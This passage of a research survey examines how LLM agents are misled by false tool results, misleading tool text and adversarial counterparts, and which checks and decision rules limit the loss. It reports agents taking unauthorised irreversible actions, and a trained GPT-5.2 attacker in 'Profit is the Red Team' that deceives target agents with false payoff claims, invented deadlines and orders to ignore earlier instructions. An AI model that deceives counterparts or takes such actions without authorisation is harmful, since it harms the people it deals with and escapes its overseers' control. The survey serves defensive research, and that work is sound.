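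One altered result was often enough to mislead an agent. On 34 numerical tasks, agents built with the LangGraph framework answered every question correctly when the tool results were accurate. With a false result, the success rate fell to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, 38% for Qwen3.6-35B and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents never called a tool whose result the software could alter, so these figures understate the effect on agents that received a false result.

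Tao and Yin then compared four arrangements on 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows success rates when the software altered one result per task. People also graded a separate sample of 20 tasks because the automatic scorer sometimes missed correct answers.

| Arrangement | Automatic score, 118 tasks | Human score, 20 tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 89% | 80% | 17 seconds |
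| Two separate runs, keeping the later answer | 100% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| A later run told to verify the earlier answer | 90% | 100% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist for both runs | 97% | 95% | 40 seconds |

Success was 89% without the checklist and 97% with it, but the control, which was two separate runs of the task with no instruction to check anything, did at least as well. The software altered only one result across both runs, so the second run usually received accurate data. The benefit came at least partly from this new data and can't be credited to careful verification. The same may be true of the perfect scores that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi found when models had to reconsider, since that study had no plain repeat for comparison.

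The automatic scorer gave the agent told to verify 80% on the 20 sampled tasks, while the human graders gave it 100%. Much of its apparent disadvantage may therefore come from the scoring, so it would also be wrong to conclude that telling an agent to verify makes it worse.

A smaller experiment with 24 questions about public tables varied the data directly. When the agent could get accurate data on its later attempt, it succeeded in all 48 tries by starting again and in 47 of 48 by reviewing its earlier work. When every copy of the relevant value was false, it failed in all 48 tries with each method.

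Tao and Yin also let the software alter results repeatedly, with a probability between 25% and 100% each time. Agents received a false result in 1,054 runs. In 101 of these, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. Every relevant check had also returned altered data in 78 of those 101 runs. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but that data didn't necessarily contain the right answer. How often an agent checks its work can therefore be a misleading measure of how well protected it is.

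### Verifiers that read the same misleading text

A tool can also mislead an agent when nobody has tampered with its results, because the formatter, the code that turns the tool's internal result into text for the agent, may leave out something important. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found such errors in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began with the statement that it had found 20. This was accurate about what the tool had fetched, but an agent could easily mistake it for the total.

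For 40 such cases, Jeffries wrote a clear version of the tool output and compared it with the misleading one. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered questions using each version. Separately, three verifier models received a prepared false answer along with the tool output and judged whether the output supported the answer. The table shows how often the agents made an unjustified claim and how often the verifiers accepted the false answer.

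| What the misleading text left out | Agents, misleading text | Agents, clear text | Verifiers, misleading text | Verifiers, clear text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on how much the tool searched | 100% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| A limit on the number of results | 62% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% | 60% | 47% |

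For the first three kinds of omission, all three verifiers accepted all 30 false answers when they read the misleading text and rejected all 30 when they read the clear text. The misleading text was the same text the agent had read, so the verifiers could not know what was missing. Clear labels hardly helped with IDs. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction between types of ID, for instance by rejecting a document number where the tool needs a scan number.

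The question put to a verifier also matters. Jeffries had two models judge 46 false answers that agents had written about search limits and result limits. When asked whether the tool output supported the answer, the models accepted 96%. Asking instead whether the answer was correct did not help, and they accepted 98%. Adding the missing facts but keeping the original question lowered acceptance to 61%, while adding the facts and asking about correctness lowered it to zero. A verifier that checks only for support can approve a false answer even when it works as intended.

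The clear text gave the missing facts and sometimes added instructions on what not to claim, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the facts. Jeffries also chose cases with known faults, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are.

A receipt wouldn't have helped here, because a runtime that received 20 documents would record 20 results, which would match the agent's answer. Jeffries instead had coding agents compare each formatter's text with the code behind it. The agents found further faults in the archive's system and in two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. This works because the code is separate evidence of what the tool did, but an operator usually can't read the code of a tool that a stranger runs.

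### What makes a check independent

Checking whether a statement is true requires evidence that could contradict it. Tao and Yin distinguish three ways a check can be independent: it doesn't copy the earlier result, it involves a new tool call, or it uses a different source. Their agents could make new calls, but none of the tasks offered a different source. Repeating a query worked only because the tables were accurate.

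In the earlier example, the agent thought a status checker was 90% reliable, so the checker's false outage report lowered the agent's belief that A would work from 0.9 to 0.5. Querying the checker again adds no evidence if it returns the same stored answer. But if the agent queries an equally reliable monitor that doesn't get its data from the checker, and the monitor reports that the server is up, the agent's belief returns to 0.9 and it calls A.

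The operator could check B's success rate by running jobs with known answers. If B succeeds half the time, it has about a 1% chance of passing at least nine of ten jobs, whereas a tool that succeeds 95% of the time has a 91% chance. The operator has to judge the results itself, since using B's own reports of success would mean trusting B again. B might also recognise the test jobs and handle them more carefully than real ones, so a record of how real jobs turned out is better evidence. Gathering such evidence takes time and money, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the decision.

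### Recording why a belief changed

Most agents keep no clear record of which evidence led them to which belief. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing beliefs in an explicit structure outside the language model. Each proposed change to a belief would include the evidence for it and the reliability of the source. A "Cognitive Firewall" would limit or reject changes that have weak evidence but rely heavily on "vulnerability cues", signs that a message works by exploiting the reader's weaknesses.

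Such a record would help after someone discovered a false belief. If the agent had stored B's 95% success rate with a note that it came from B's operator, an investigator could find every decision that used the figure. The record could also show that five agents' agreement came from a single source. The proposal treats such manufactured consensus as a main threat.

The firewall seems less suited to catching a plain false figure. B's operator can state a success rate without pressure or flattery, and in the POTEMKIN experiments a neutral news style misled agents more than the other styles did. To stop such a claim, the system would have to reject weak evidence even when the message looks harmless, which would also make it reject many true claims from new tools.

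The proposal appears to be untested, since the paper's outline covers the weaknesses of current systems, the design, the practical obstacles and the ethical trade-offs, but no experiment. The most similar tested system, built by Xie and colleagues, compares agents' messages with a record of confirmed claims. Its results don't show how well a firewall based on vulnerability cues would work.

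## Decision rules that limit the loss from false information

An agent can't check every claim before it acts, and some false claims will pass the checks it does make. Its operator can change how the agent compares its options so that a false figure does less harm or can't change the choice. The drawback is that an agent that guards against lies will sometimes turn down a genuine offer.

### Choosing the best worst case

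Under the most cautious rule, the agent scores each option by the lowest expected utility that option could plausibly have, then chooses the option with the highest score. The table shows this rule applied to B's claim of a 95% success rate.

| Option | Claim is false | Claim is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tool B | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Ask the user | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent chooses A, losing nothing if the claim is false and 1.5 if the claim is true. Believing the claim would have risked 3 to gain 1.5.

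This works only because the agent treats A's figures as certain. If it thinks A's success rate could be as low as 0.65, A's worst case falls to 4.5 and the agent asks the user, losing 2 if A works as well as before. An adversary only has to convince the agent that A might be unreliable. The rule protects the agent against exaggerated praise but makes it easier for an adversary to dissuade the agent from using a good tool.

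### Robust planning over many steps

A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, extends the worst-case rule to a series of decisions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973 and describes it as an active field since the mid-2000s. The agent has an uncertainty set 𝒫 containing every model of its actions' outcomes that it considers plausible, instead of a single model. It looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst model in the set, as if an adversary would pick the model after seeing the policy.

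The ordinary Bellman equation gains a minimum over the set:

V(s) = max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} Σₐ π(a | s) × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s*. A computer can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each application shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size.

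#### The size of the set

A simple uncertainty set lets each probability differ from its estimate by up to a radius ε. Suppose the agent starts from B's claimed rate of 0.95 and applies the radius only to B. B's worst-case expected utility is then 8.5 − 10ε, so the agent returns to A once ε exceeds 0.15. This protects the agent even if the set doesn't include B's true rate of 0.5.

But if the agent applies the same radius to A, both scores fall by the same amount, so it never returns to A. It prefers B until ε exceeds 0.35, and then asks the user. To be useful, the radius must be larger for a stranger's claim than for one from a tool with a long record. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius to the number of observations behind each estimate. This would work as long as the agent doesn't count the provider's claims as observations.

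A larger set protects against more falsehoods but also makes the agent give up more reward when nobody is lying, especially over a long horizon. With γ at 0.99, a robust agent whose set includes the 1% risk of breakdown per step from the earlier example would give up almost half its reward to do safer work, even if nobody had lied to it.

A worst-case rule also can't rank options whose worst cases are equally bad. If two new tools cost the same and either might always fail, the rule rates them equally, even if one is better under every other plausible model. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) adds a tie-breaker. Among the policies with the best worst case, the agent chooses one that isn't dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under some. This keeps the same worst-case guarantee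 and adds little computation.

#### Falsehoods that can't all be true at once

These calculations are usually efficient only if the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary can choose the probabilities independently in each situation. For general sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rectangularity can make the agent too pessimistic, because a rectangular set includes combinations of errors that could never occur. For example, figures from the same log may all be wrong in the same direction, but a rectangular set also allows them to be wrong in different directions.

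Within a single situation, the set can still link the options, and the best policy may then be to choose between them at random. Suppose A's true success rate might be 0.65 and B's might be 0.5, but at most one of their stated figures is false. A's expected utility is 4.5 in the worst case and B's is 4, so asking the user, with an expected utility of 5, looks best. But an agent that chooses A 64% of the time and B otherwise has an expected utility of at least 5.9, whichever figure is false. This works only if the adversary can't predict which tool the agent will choose on a given occasion.

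A robust agent can also learn from the results of its actions. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to the reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which of the two possible models is true. An agent that ignores its history can do no better than toss a coin every time. An agent that tosses a coin once, then repeats the action if it worked and switches if it didn't, raises its guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The adversary in this example can't change the model after picking it. A provider that performs well on the first call and badly afterwards would defeat the strategy.

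### Gathering evidence for a robust choice

An agent that can collect evidence before deciding has to choose what to ask. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, studied problems such as choosing a treatment for a new patient after looking up how some earlier patients responded. Some of the new patient's details, written x, may be off by up to ε. Each decision *d* gets a robust value, its lowest utility within that range:

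V(d) = min U(d, x′) over all x′ within ε of x

The robust best decision is the one with the highest V. The decision-maker doesn't know U exactly, so the method keeps a probability distribution over U and calculates how likely each decision is to be the robust best. It then requests the earlier patient's result that is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which decision is the robust best. A standard method instead looks for the best decision assuming that all the new patient's details are accurate.

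Harikumar and colleagues prove that guarding against errors never gives a guaranteed value above the ordinary optimum, and that increasing the radius ε, which sets how large an error the method guards against, never raises that value. They also compared their method with five others on artificial data with three possible decisions. The results of one decision changed smoothly with the details, while those of the other two changed erratically. When they perturbed the details by up to 0.3 or 0.5, their method did best on average, in the worst 10% of cases and in the worst case. Without perturbations, the standard method was more accurate than theirs. A small radius worked best against small perturbations and a medium one against larger perturbations.

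They also tested their method on data from patients with knee osteoarthritis, with body mass index as the unreliable detail and five possible follow-up times as the decisions. It generally matched or beat the other methods at a radius of 0.7. At a radius of 20, far beyond any plausible error, it did worse than several of them. These comparisons depend on a linear model, which predicted the results of decisions that patients had not received. In the artificial one-variable test, their method took 271 seconds to choose each query, and the standard method took 163.

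The method needs someone to identify the unreliable details in advance, and it assumes honest answers to its queries. It could help an agent decide which of B's past jobs to examine, but not if B's operator supplied the records.

### When to pay for a check

Suppose the agent could buy a perfect check of B's claim, and let *q* be its probability that the claim is false. Without a check, A is worth 7 and B is worth 8.5 − 4.5q, so the agent should choose B if *q* is below 1/3 and A if it is above. With a check, it would choose B if the claim is true and A if it is false, for an average of 8.5 − 1.5q. The difference between this and the better unchecked option is the value of the check:

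- 3q if *q* is at most 1/3, because the check saves the agent from losing 3 on a false claim
- 1.5 × (1 − q) if *q* is above 1/3, because the check lets the agent gain 1.5 from a true claim

| Probability *q* that the claim is false | Choice without a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | A or B | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | A | 0.3 |

Checking the claim is therefore worth at most 1 to the agent for a single decision. If the agent expects to make ten such decisions and B's quality won't change, a check could be worth up to 10, though the agent might learn the truth from the first few calls anyway.

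*q* is hard to estimate because the chance of a lie, unlike the chance of a random fault, depends on how the agent decides. Suppose the check costs 0.3, so it is worthwhile only when *q* is between 0.1 and 0.8. If few providers lie, agents stop checking, lying becomes profitable and *q* rises. If agents always check, lying becomes unprofitable, *q* falls and the checks are no longer worth their cost. A record of honest behaviour doesn't settle *q* either, because a provider can build one to exploit later.

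An agent can check claims at random, often enough to make lying unprofitable. If a provider gains *g* from a successful lie and loses *f* when caught, the agent has to check at least a fraction g/(g + f) of claims. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, checking one claim in ten is enough. With no penalty, lying is still slightly profitable even if the agent checks nearly every claim. A marketplace that removes dishonest providers raises the penalty, so every agent that uses it can check far fewer claims.

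### Caps on value and limits on actions

An agent can cap the utility it assigns to any outcome without estimating *q*. In the earlier example of a very large payoff, a 1% chance of 1,000 made a worthless tool appear to have an expected utility of 9. With a cap of 10, the tool's expected utility falls to 0.01 × 10 − 1 = −0.9, and promising a larger payoff doesn't raise it. To beat A, the provider would have to convince the agent that the payoff is more than 80% likely. The cap doesn't stop an ordinary lie about a success rate, such as B's, because success there is worth only 10.

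The objection to the cap is that some large stakes are real. If the tool really did offer a 1% chance of 1,000, the capped agent would choose A and lose 2 in expected utility. Capping the losses it counts as well would protect the agent from extreme threats but make it less careful. The earlier version of B leaks personal details on one call in ten, a harm of −50, and is really worth 3.5. If the agent counts no harm as worse than −10, B scores 9.5 − 1 − 1 = 7.5, and the agent prefers it to A despite knowing about the leak. It may be better to refer any stake above the limit to a person than to treat it as small.

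An operator can also limit the agent's actions instead of changing how it values outcomes. A budget stops an agent that keeps paying for the same result because of false errors, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing B. B is cheaper than A, so the agent would stay within its budget and still lose 3 because of B's failures.

An agent that learns it was given false information can't undo an irreversible action, so limiting such actions reduces the lasting harm. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises that an agent doing high-stakes work pause for human confirmation before taking one. If asking lowers utility by 5 and paying the wrong account lowers it by 200, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong account exceeds 2.5%, assuming the user would notice the error. A user who sees only the same false invoice that the agent saw will probably approve the payment.

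*Agents' Last Doubt* tested a controller that chose between asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one, with a penalty for irreversible actions that lacked the required authorisation. On unfamiliar tasks with three Qwen3 models, the controller raised the average score by 0.02 to 0.06, although two of the three gains could have been due to chance. Unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every test of the final controller for which the paper reports them. A penalty depends on the controller predicting the risk of an error correctly, and it still lets the agent accept that risk in exchange for other benefits. Software that refuses every unauthorised irreversible action does not need that prediction or allow that exchange.

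### Training an adversary to maximise profit

An adversary can adapt to any of these rules, so testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks may make it look safer than it is. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) let an attacker practise against each agent in four economic games. The attacker, always GPT-5.2, started with ordinary instructions to maximise its own payoff. A search program then wrote variations of these instructions, tried them against the target and kept the most profitable. The program's only feedback was the attacker's profit, and it had no list of tactics.

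In one game, two players bargained over how to split 100. Each had a cost of 30, so a deal left a total profit of 40 and no deal left both players with 0. The table gives average profits over 20 games per condition. The last column shows the target's average profit against the same trained attacker after the researchers added defensive rules to the target's prompt.

| Target | Attacker, before training | Attacker, after training | Target, after training | Target, with added rules |
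|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Without the added rules, every target did worse on average than if it had refused every offer. When GPT-5.2 accepted a deal, it lost more than most of the other models. It looks relatively resistant in the third column probably because it refused some deals. The two players' average profits add up to only 26 instead of 40, which is consistent with GPT-5.2 refusing to deal in 7 of the 20 games and letting the attacker take about 60 in each of the other 13.

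The attacker's profit also rose against every target in the other games. In a negotiation over renting computing power, five of the six targets sold below cost on average. In another game, the players had to contribute a total of 100 to a project worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid for the whole project every time. In an auction for an item worth 30 to both bidders, training raised the attacker's average profit from between 4 and 14 to between 17 and 29, depending on the target.

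The attacker sometimes gave false information about outcomes, such as claiming that the game calculated profits differently and that a terrible offer was therefore generous. It also invented deadlines, spending limits and technical faults. Wang and colleagues say the attacker didn't rely mainly on prompt injection, but several groups of tactics in their classification involve orders to ignore earlier instructions. The losses therefore can't all be attributed to false beliefs.

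#### Rules learned from the losses

Wang and colleagues built the defence by selecting the most damaging games and having the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They added the list to the model's prompt without retraining the model. This made the average profit positive for all six models in the bargaining game and ended the most extreme losses in the auction.

The added rules only partly restored the targets' earnings, to between 1.6 and 9.3, compared with about 20 against the untrained attacker. MiniMax-M2.5 did little better than an agent that refused every deal. Each target knew its own cost, so simple software that rejected any share below 30 would have guaranteed a profit of at least 0 in the bargaining game. Such a limit works even if the model doesn't recognise a lie, though it wouldn't secure a good deal.

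The main test used the same attacker whose games had produced the rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the defended agents still do well in most settings after the attacker retrains, though a minority of cases need further rounds of defence. They did not compare the defended agents' results when dealing with honest partners, so they cannot rule out that the rules also make agents reject fair offers. The method needs an outcome that software can score. The attacker could also practise repeatedly against an unchanging target, which a real adversary may not be able to do.

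### Evidence from language-model agents

Of these defences, only the prompt rules from Wang and colleagues have been tested on language-model agents against a deliberate adversary. The work on worst-case choice and robust MDPs consists of theorems and numerical experiments, and Harikumar and colleagues tested statistical models. To apply a robust rule to a language model, a developer would need separate software that stores a plausible range for each tool's success rate and makes the final choice. It would have to set these ranges from records the tool providers don't control. If the language model estimated the ranges after reading the tool descriptions, a false description could both raise the estimated success rate and narrow the range around it.

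Researchers have tested how language models acquire information, but with noise rather than deliberate lies. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which agents pay to reveal parts of a grid while their observations are unreliable. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) proposes prompting a model to gather information before it makes or revises a plan, and tests this in text simulations with noisy dynamics. Neither paper includes an adversary that targets the agent's rule for when to check information.

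Caps on utility also remain mostly theoretical for these agents. The closest tested example is a controller by Liu and colleagues that clips a language model's estimates to the range 0 to 1. Their experiments had no adversary, so they don't show whether clipping reduces the loss from a false promise.
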